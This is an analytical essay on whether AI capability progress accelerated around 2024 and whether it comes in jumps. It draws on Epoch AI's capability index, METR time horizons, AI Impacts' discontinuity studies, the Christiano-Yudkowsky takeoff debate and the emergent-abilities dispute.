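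In December 2025, Epoch AI fitted a single straight line and a line with one bend to the highest ECI score at each date since December 2021. The best-fitting bend was on April 8, 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. For scale, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 is 20 points.

Epoch AI was fairly confident that progress had sped up, but much less sure by how much and when. A line with a bend scored better than a straight line in 80% to 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the test penalized the bent line's extra flexibility. The 90% confidence intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Epoch AI found a similar bend in METR's data, with progress speeding up by 40% in October 2024.

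The bend in the ECI trend comes five months before OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. The fitting method may explain this gap. Epoch AI required the two parts of the line to meet, so the line could bend but not jump. If reasoning models caused scores to jump that September, the line would have to steepen earlier to reach the higher scores.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) allowed for a jump. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability: a straight line, a line with at most one bend, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five curves that steepen over time in different ways. Because a flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, the study fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point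 and repeated the process.

Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across the three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so it is unclear from the data whether the pace changed once or is still increasing.

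The fourth measure was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. A single straight line fitted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers now train them for. Alternatively, there may have been too little data to detect a change, since WeirdML covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

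Epoch AI's label for the split is also less precise than it seems, because developers made several changes around the time of o1's release. They began using more reinforcement learning, spending more computing power on each answer and training models to write out intermediate steps. The trend lines cannot separate the effects of these changes. Bigger training runs do not appear to have been the main cause of the speed-up, because training compute grew at about the same rate before and after 2024.

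Epoch AI's latest trend line, based on data of September 1, 2026, is straight and rises 14 points a year from September 2024. The corresponding line for other models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises 6 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the highest score, 162.5, in June 2026. No model had beaten it by September, when the trend line was at about 165. Such a lull is not unusual, because the record also went unbroken for more than three months after December 2024.

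The newest data may show a second speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied progress inside Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning.

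As a rough check, Anthropic's best score in Epoch AI's public data rose by 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and by 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, from then until Claude Fable 5. Some of the faster progress was catching up, because Sonnet 4.5 was a few points behind the best model of its time and Fable 5 took the lead. The record score across all companies rose steadily over the same period.

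### A speed-up or a recovery

How large the 2024 speed-up looks depends on the starting date, because measured performance rose little in the year after GPT-4. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, the highest ECI score rose only 1.5 points between March 2023 and early April 2024. METR's time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, about half a doubling in 14 months. A trend line that starts in 2023 or 2024 therefore starts during or just after this slow period.

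Before the lull, the best ECI score rose from 109 in December 2021 to 126 with GPT-4, or about 13 points a year, which is close to the current rate. On these numbers, the field slowed down in 2023 and then returned to its earlier pace. The evidence is weak, though, because few benchmarks cover the older models, and the confidence interval for the December 2021 score runs from 89 to 116.

METR's figures support a real speed-up. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the time horizon doubled every 190 to 230 days, depending on which of GPT-2's two 2019 release dates is used. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled about every 150 days, even with the slow year included. I think progress has been faster since 2024 than its long-run average, but comparing it only with 2023 exaggerates the change.

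### Why the gains may be concentrated in mathematics and programming

Reinforcement learning requires grading many thousands of outputs. A computer can grade code by running it against tests, and it can often grade mathematics by comparing the final answer with the correct one. A choice of research direction can't be graded as easily, because its merits may take months to show. Developers have therefore had both the means and a strong commercial reason to push hardest on mathematics and code.

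The measures that show a speed-up rely heavily on the same two subjects. Almost all of METR's original tasks involve software, and a program can score the result of every one. Epoch AI warns that its findings may not apply to work that is harder to check.

METR's newest results give some support to this warning. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are currently weaker at judgment than at coding, but it would take repeated measurements over several years to show whether their judgment is also improving more slowly.

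METR has some evidence pointing the other way. When it estimated time horizons in other fields, it found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. If this holds more widely, a field in which AI is weak now may be a few years behind programming but improving at the same speed. WeirdML consists of programming problems and still showed no speed-up, so the way a test is set up may matter as much as its subject.

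### Doubts about the scales

An ECI point does not correspond to anything physical. The estimates would fit the benchmark scores equally well if Epoch AI added a constant to every capability and every difficulty, or stretched the whole scale. Epoch AI fixes the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Because these values are arbitrary, it would be meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

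Shifting the scale or stretching it evenly does not affect the speed-up, because the ratio of the slopes before and after the bend stays the same. Stretching the upper end more than the lower end would change that ratio, and could turn a straight line into a curve or a curve into a straight line. The speed-up estimate therefore depends on the assumption of an S-shaped curve, which rules out most such uneven scales.

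Time horizons are measured in minutes and hours, but equal multiples of them may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time people take. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

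Models crossed this easy stretch between early 2023 and late 2024. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, the horizon's growth in those years overstates how much the models improved, and the same growth later required more improvement. The speed-up in underlying ability would then be larger than the speed-up in the horizon. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

METR's human times are also uncertain, as the small number of timed long tasks suggests. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (November 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about these times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, never changed by more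 than 10%.

An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor does not change the growth rate, just as a constant messiness tax does not. Only an error that grows with the length of the task would change it. METR may have introduced such an error by hiring stronger people for the harder tasks. They would have finished sooner than typical professionals, making the longest tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

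### Two measures with common flaws

The ECI and the time horizon agree closely on the speed-up, but they may not be independent evidence for it. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon (R² = 0.85). By their formula, a rise of 8.3 ECI points a year corresponds to 3.6-fold yearly growth in the time horizon, and 15.5 points a year to 11-fold growth. These rates are close to METR's own figures for the periods from 2019 and from 2024, respectively.

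But the two measures would also agree if they shared a bias. Both rely mostly on tasks with answers that a computer can check, scores on both can rise when developers train models on similar tasks, and both usually track the best score at each date. Tracking the best score might make more frequent releases look like faster progress, but Epoch AI tested for this and found that its conclusions held. It could not rule out bias from the first two features in the same way.

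*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Forecasters often want to predict capability from training compute, but only seven of the systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Companies had published too little about 19 of the 27 closed systems for anyone to estimate their compute. METR was also the source of 73% of the quantitative results, so an error in its method would affect most of the record. When METR changed its tasks, a model with twice another's horizon on the old version had, on average, 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one.

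Costa chose the systems for this audit, so the percentages do not describe the whole field. The overlap is also somewhat better than the audit suggests. The audit includes no time horizons for open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, but METR measured several of them with its older tests, including DeepSeek-R1 at 27 minutes. The criticism matters most for forecasts that depend on compute. Extending a trend in time horizons requires only release dates, provided METR's tests remain comparable from one version to the next.

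### Whether the curve will flatten

An S-curve rises ever faster until its midpoint, then slows and levels off, so its early part looks much like exponential growth. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential curve does. Their best fit put the midpoint at June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

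The simple version of their argument has already failed. An S-curve's midpoint is at half its final height, so a midpoint in mid-2025, when the best models in their data had horizons of about an hour and a half to two hours, implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in their data and reached 4.8 hours on the same version of the tests. Opus 4.6 followed at 12 hours. Their method probably contributed to the mistake. They measured the curve's errors in minutes rather than ratios, so a handful of recent models with long horizons determined nearly all of the fit.

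Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a system's performance as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning:

horizon = a · base · (1 + c · reasoning)

Each component eventually levels off, but if reasoning starts to rise quickly as the base slows down, their product can keep growing almost exponentially. Ge and colleagues proved that a longer series of evenly spaced S-curves does the same until the last one passes its midpoint, and then flattens. They estimated midpoints of November 2024 for the base and June 2026 for reasoning. On this view, exponential growth will continue only if researchers keep finding new sources of improvement. Ge and colleagues also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

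The anonymous post *METR Time Horizons* predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027. When reasoning models were new, reinforcement learning used a small share of the computing power for training, so developers could expand it much faster than their total budgets. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o3 used about 10% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for its initial training, and xAI's presentation of Grok 4 implied roughly equal amounts for the two. If those figures are right, some developers used up most of their room for this faster growth in 2025.

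No clear slowdown had appeared by late 2026. The ECI trend was linear up to June, and METR's November results still showed the time horizon doubling in less than four months. This counts against an early plateau, but not against the general idea of stacked S-curves, which fits both the fast growth since 2024 and the lull before it.

### How forecasts from these trends have fared

Forecasts of time horizons depend heavily on the choice of trend. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted what it would be at the end of the year. The long-run doubling time implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent faster pace was real, and gave an 80% chance that the result would be below about 40 hours.

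The forecast looked too low within seven weeks, when METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, more than double the horizon of two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026) explained the error in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but did not take the new estimate literally, since its confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, which also suggested that the forecast was too low. Cotra concluded that agents were unlikely to be failing half of all 24-hour tasks by December, and doubted that METR could measure their horizons by then.

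METR's new tests allow a rough comparison. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025, the three main doubling times give these predictions for November 20, 2026:

| Doubling time | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 19 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 36 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 89 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours, so the horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra is closest to the middle prediction and at the top of Cotra's original range. The long-run trend predicted less than half the reported value, and the steepest recent trend predicted more than twice that value. This is a single comparison between two different sets of tasks, so using it to choose a trend line for 2027 would be risky.

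In March 2025, METR extended the long-run trend and predicted that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. A horizon of one working week would have to double twice to reach a month, which would take about seven months at the pace METR measured in November 2026.

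## Whether single breakthroughs broke the trend

The acceleration of 2024 changed the slope of the trend, but a breakthrough could also raise performance in a single step. Popular histories of AI usually credit several systems with such jumps, including AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-3. These systems surprised many people, but a system can lie close to the trend and still surprise people who never looked at it. AI Impacts measures a jump by the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that it equals, which makes it possible to check how far a system departed from the trend.

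### Sizing a jump in years

The method in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) compares the gain from each new development with the gain the old trend would have produced in the same time. If a measure was rising by g units a year, and a new record beats the last one by d units after t years, then

size of jump = d/g − t

Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and is now 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Since five years have passed, the jump equals the other 95 years of progress. For an exponential trend, the same calculation applies to the logarithms of the values.

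AI Impacts counts jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and larger ones as large. It calls a jump robust if, in its judgment, the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported the results for 37 technological trends (AI Impacts' main page counts 38). Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and five more caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 departed from trends that were too noisy or too short for the departure to mean much. These are the ten:

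| Event | Date | Measure | Size of jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
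| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in about a third of the technology trends it studied. Because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, that share is best read as a loose upper bound for technology trends in general.

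How that bound applies to AI depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. Large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of trend, which gives any one decade a 1% chance. They also made up 1.4% of new data points, so a field that adds 20 data points in a decade has a 25% chance of at least one jump. AI sets records often, so the higher figure is probably closer, although the choice of trends inflates both.

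### What kinds of technology jumped

Jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of ships. Including doubtful cases, Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for these features and 0.7 per trend for everything else. One likely reason is that few people were trying to maximize these features. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners ran it at a loss and never filled its holds. The German army built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians, and such a gun may have been feasible for years before anyone thought it worth building.

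Other jumps happened when a technology passed a threshold on a different measure. The first airplane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ships. But crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles, and by the time airplanes had it, in 1919, they were around four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing speed therefore jumped in one day, although airplanes had improved gradually over sixteen years.

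Nuclear weapons and the new superconductor depended on discoveries in basic physics. The size of a jump depends on what is measured and which curve is fitted to earlier progress. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of the trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if the analyst fits a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential, to the earlier growth of warships.

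Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, then began rising by 5.7. Grace described this as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a sign that faster progress may follow.

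### Candidates from AI

The table gives rough sizes for the five most plausible jumps in AI. AI Impacts measured the first two.

| Candidate | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | Errors in labeling images | 3 to 6 |
| Computer chess (2008) | Elo rating | 4 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Elo rating at Go | 6 to 11 |
| Transformer (2017) | Training compute saved | 1.5 to 4 |
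| GPT-3 (2020) | Time horizon | less than 1 |

**AlexNet.** In the ImageNet contest, programs labeled photographs. AlexNet mislabeled 16.4% of them, while every other entry from 2010 to 2012 mislabeled at least 25%, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. The best error rate had been 28.2% in 2010, a figure that AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* supplies, and 25.8% in 2011. The size of the jump can be worked out on three scales:

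| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain to 2011 | Gain to 2012 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (%) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 |
| 100 divided by the error rate | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 |

AI Impacts prefers the last two scales, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend on all three scales, but that trend is based on only one year's improvement. If the 2011 winner had improved by 1 percentage point instead of 2.4, AlexNet would have been almost ten years ahead even on the first scale.

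More expensive hardware explains little of AlexNet's gain, since Alex Krizhevsky trained the network on two consumer graphics cards that any rival could have bought. The cards did make it practical to train a network of that size. AlexNet was clearly ahead of its rivals, but the record is too short to establish whether it broke the trend.

Elo ratings predict chess results from the difference between two players' ratings, so a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% in games between them. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since 1984 by playing them against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump up to 2018 equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years.

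Part of that jump came from hardware. The association moved some programs to a much faster computer just as a stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points, about the difference between this jump and the smaller ones on lists that kept their old computers.

The best-known moment in computer chess, the 1997 defeat of world champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's Deep Blue, left little mark on a steady trend. Deep Blue depended on a supercomputer. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that a much later program, Stockfish 8, plays at about 3,400 Elo on recent hardware and still reaches about 3,000 with the power of a 1997 home computer. Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a machine available in 1994. Good enough hardware was therefore on sale before good enough software existed, and IBM made up for weaker software with more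 computing power.

Go is the hardest case for the view that AI progress has no large jumps. Paul Christiano, a researcher who expects mostly gradual progress, roughly estimated in 2021 that Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year. A stone is the head start that makes up for a fixed difference in strength. By his estimate, the first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, which put it barely ahead of the trend, and about one of those stones came from using more computing power during play.

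AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, was another eight stones better. Christiano first estimated that it was about six years ahead of schedule. In Elo points, it was about eleven years ahead. It was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which would have taken sixteen years at the old rate of about 200 points a year but took five. Faster hardware accounted for at least two of those eleven years, and ratings from games a program plays against itself tend to exaggerate differences. Christiano settled on about ten years, which is right at AI Impacts' threshold. AI Impacts has not investigated the claim.

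Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects sudden change, suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit of measurement afterwards because they made the progress look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph of the earlier trend dated from before AlphaGo. Both agreed that the gain came partly from DeepMind putting far more people and computing power into Go than the hobbyists and small teams before it.

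Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer gave an eightfold saving in compute in their small models, which equals three doublings of training compute, or a year and a half of growth at the time. The 350-fold saving they extrapolate for 2023 equals a little over four years of growth. But this larger saving appeared only over six years, as developers built larger models. It therefore depended on extra hardware as well as the new design, and no single model received all of it at once.

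**GPT-3.** GPT-3 has nearly the same design as GPT-2 but about a hundred times as many weights, so extra computing power explains almost all of the gain. By METR's estimates, the time horizon doubled just over twice between the two models. That is 14 months of progress at the long-run rate, and GPT-3 came out 6 to 15 months after GPT-2, depending on which GPT-2 release one counts. The estimates are very uncertain at such short horizons, but they show no sign of a big jump.

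But nobody could have made this calculation in 2020, because METR had not yet begun to measure time horizons. People then saw a program that could suddenly do many things its predecessor could not, and Yudkowsky asked in 2021 what measure would have captured that.

### Christiano's case for precursors

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about these examples because they disagree about future progress. Christiano reasons that anyone who can build a valuable system could have built a slightly worse one slightly earlier, and that the worse version would usually have been worth something. Its success attracts money and researchers, who soon find the easy improvements. By the time a field spends billions of dollars a year, a small team is unlikely to find a cheap, large gain that everyone else has missed.

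On this view, jumps should be common only where few people are trying to make progress. AlphaGo is therefore not very surprising, because a large company had entered a field where a single programmer could previously hold the record. The results for ships and guns also fit, since the jumps came mostly in features that few people were trying to maximize.

Christiano turned this into a prediction about the world economy, which now doubles in about 25 years. He expected that if AI transforms the economy, output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast transition about a one-in-three chance.

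### Yudkowsky's case against smooth curves

Yudkowsky argues that a slightly worse technology can have a much smaller effect. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, so n generations multiply the number of neutrons by kⁿ. After 10,000 generations, fewer than one neutron remains for every 20,000 at the start if k is 0.999, but the number has grown about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. The reactor with the lower k is useless as a source of power, even though the two are almost identical.

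His second objection is that progress may look smooth only in hindsight. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about it, and when it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The growth rate is the same in both years, but someone with only rough, indirect measurements would notice little change in the first year and a revolution in the second.

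Yudkowsky also thinks Christiano overestimates how thoroughly people search for valuable ideas. Investors can put a lot of money into a broad field and still miss the idea that turns out to matter. When AlphaGo appeared, companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of similar size and resources was trying to build anything like it.

Yudkowsky's favorite example of a jump is the evolution of humans. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, while AI companies work directly on making their systems useful and would soon adopt any easy change that made a product ten times better. This seems a good reason to give the comparison little weight, but it assumes that companies know which changes to try.

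Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on a test, because both expected existing trends to continue in the near term. But they differed on whether AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance. Christiano first gave it less than 4%, then decided that this was too low. Models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so Yudkowsky better forecast the speed of progress. The result is weaker evidence that progress comes in jumps, because a slightly worse system from Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal standard a year before.

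### Hanson's evidence from citations

Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky on this subject in 2008, considered whether research progress is "lumpy", meaning that a few big advances provide most of the value. He argued that most of the value of innovation in general comes from many small improvements, and that one AlphaGo Zero should change this estimate no more than one large earthquake changes estimates of how earthquakes are distributed. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence that progress is lumpy.

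Larger advances should attract more citations, so citation counts offered a way to check whether progress in machine learning depended unusually heavily on a few large advances. In most disciplines, the ratio of a paper's citations to the average for papers from the same field and year follows nearly the same distribution. If machine learning were unusual, its most important papers should have higher ratios than those in other fields, but Hanson expected that they would not.

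This argument is based on fields in general, since Hanson did not present separate figures for machine learning. It also assumes that citations reflect the size of an advance and not just its rank. Suppose the best paper of the year is worth ten ordinary papers in one field and a thousand in another. If citations depend only on rank, both papers could receive the same multiple of their field's average citations. Hanson acknowledged this possibility but thought rank alone was unlikely to explain the pattern.

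Even a perfect measure of research advances might not show a jump in results. Before the first atomic bomb, many separate improvements each added nothing to the largest possible nuclear explosion, but together they raised it from zero to about 20,000 tons of TNT. Someone studying the papers could have found many modest advances and no sign of their combined effect.

### Deep learning as a neglected approach

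Christiano's premise that valuable ideas attract effort early is hard to reconcile with the neglect of neural networks before AlexNet. AlexNet was trained on only two graphics cards, so the experiment was cheap. If promising methods reliably attracted effort, someone should have paid for one like it earlier.

The investment that followed shortened the doubling time of training compute from about 20 months to six. Ten years then brought 20 doublings, which would have taken 33 years at the old rate. By 2020, the largest training runs were therefore about 23 years ahead of the earlier trend, even though AlexNet's own jump in performance equaled only three to six years of progress. A test for a single large jump can miss a change in growth rate that matters much more.

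AlexNet came out in 2012, so it cannot have started this change if the change began in 2010, but that date is approximate. Before AlexNet, some researchers were already training larger networks on graphics chips. AlexNet led many more to do the same, and large companies soon competed to hire its creators.

On Christiano's view, deep learning would be a rare kink in the trend from a time when the field was small. He argues that new methods usually start out worse than old ones, and that people in a small field may ignore them until they take the lead. In a large field, investors notice earlier, so the new method's progress is visible before it overtakes the old one. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would look quite different within 20 years, but unlikely within five.

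It is hard to decide which field to count. Before the Wright brothers, few people worked on airplanes, but many worked on balloons and airships. Few people worked on neural networks in 2008, but many worked on machine learning and far more on software. Anyone who defines the field after a breakthrough can always make it small enough for the jump to seem normal, so the theory can't predict anything unless its supporters define the field beforehand.

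Today it is natural to treat frontier AI as a single field, and that field is not neglected. A small team with a better method would have to beat companies that spend billions of dollars a year and can copy a good idea quickly, so a repeat of AlexNet is less likely. But progress still accelerated with reasoning models in 2024, so heavy spending has not prevented changes in the rate of progress. Most of the money also goes to closely related designs, and a very different approach could still be as short of researchers as neural networks were in 2008.

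## How steady improvement produces sudden success on a task

When a task has many steps and a mistake at any one of them spoils the result, a system can go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding without any breakthrough. If the system gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps | Steps completed with 50% probability |
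|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | about 0% | 3 |
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

When reliability per step rises from 95% to 99%, success on the 20-step task rises by 46 percentage points. Someone who tests only single steps sees a good system get slightly better, even though it has gone from usually failing the whole task to usually completing it.

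The last column comes from a formula in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, for the number of steps H that a system completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the time horizon, H. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) combines this with scaling laws. As compute grows exponentially, the error rate shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so H grows exponentially. Exponential growth in time horizons could therefore come from error rates that fall by a smaller amount each year.

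The change is less sudden than it may look in the table. To go from 10% to 90% success on 20 steps, the error rate per step must fall from 11% to 0.5%, or more than four halvings. If the error rate halves every seven months, in line with the long-run trend in time horizons, the rise takes about two and a half years. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, it takes about 16 months.

### Why real tasks depart from the formula

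Steps are rarely independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks that involve sending requests to other software. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did them separately. The formula therefore predicts 35% success on a chain of 20, but the model succeeded 73% of the time. Across all the models, the formula predicted 41% and the result was 74%, excluding two sets of chains that no model completed.

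Part of this gap comes from the grading, which counts only the final subtask and the earlier ones it depends on. The rest probably arises because a model that can handle the early subtasks in a given setting can usually handle the later ones. Results from repeated attempts at the same task are also correlated. GPT-5.4 mini passed 68.5% of all its attempts. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the model would have passed all five attempts on 15% of the tasks. It did so on 42%, because it nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others.

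In *h1* (2025), a model solved 83% of single grade-school math problems. At the same accuracy on each problem in a chain, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 57% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35% and 20%.

One reason is that mistakes can lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task requires no planning, and the 32-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen3 was almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50%. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Models did worse on later turns when the record of earlier turns contained planted errors. Earlier errors did not have this effect on reasoning models, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single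 turn.

A system that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better than the formula predicts. Suppose it gets 95% of steps right at the first attempt and fixes four out of five errors. It then gets 99% of steps right after corrections, which raises its chance of completing a 20-step task from 36% to 82%.

Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. If the error rate were constant, the best public models of early 2026, with a 12-hour time horizon, would have an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours, but METR measured 1.5 hours. Success rates therefore fall more gradually with task length than the formula predicts, and on a varied set of tasks they should also rise more gradually as models improve. The sharpest jumps should come on single tasks or on tests with very similar problems.

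### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute that began in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper plotted published scores for several families of models against training compute. On many tests, the scores stayed near chance across several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose steeply.

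GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that most of these jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability p. As p rises, its chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right, about p^L, stays near zero for a long time and then climbs, while the expected number of wrong tokens, L · (1 − p), falls steadily.

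"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scores jumped as the models got larger when each answer was marked right or wrong, but improved fairly smoothly when wrong tokens were counted in the same outputs. With more test questions, even the smallest model got some answers exactly right. The paper also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most 5 of its 39 main scoring methods produced a jump, and two all-or-nothing methods accounted for over 92% of the jumps that earlier researchers had identified.

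Three-digit addition shows how steady improvement can produce sudden success. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites the accuracy of three models on this task. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the accuracy per answer.

| Weights in the model | Correct answers | Implied accuracy per digit |
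|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The share of correct answers rises by 6 points per doubling in size between the first two models and by 19 points per doubling between the last two. The implied accuracy per digit rises by 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so the acceleration disappears. The large gap between 13 and 175 billion weights also makes the rise look more abrupt, because there is no model in between.

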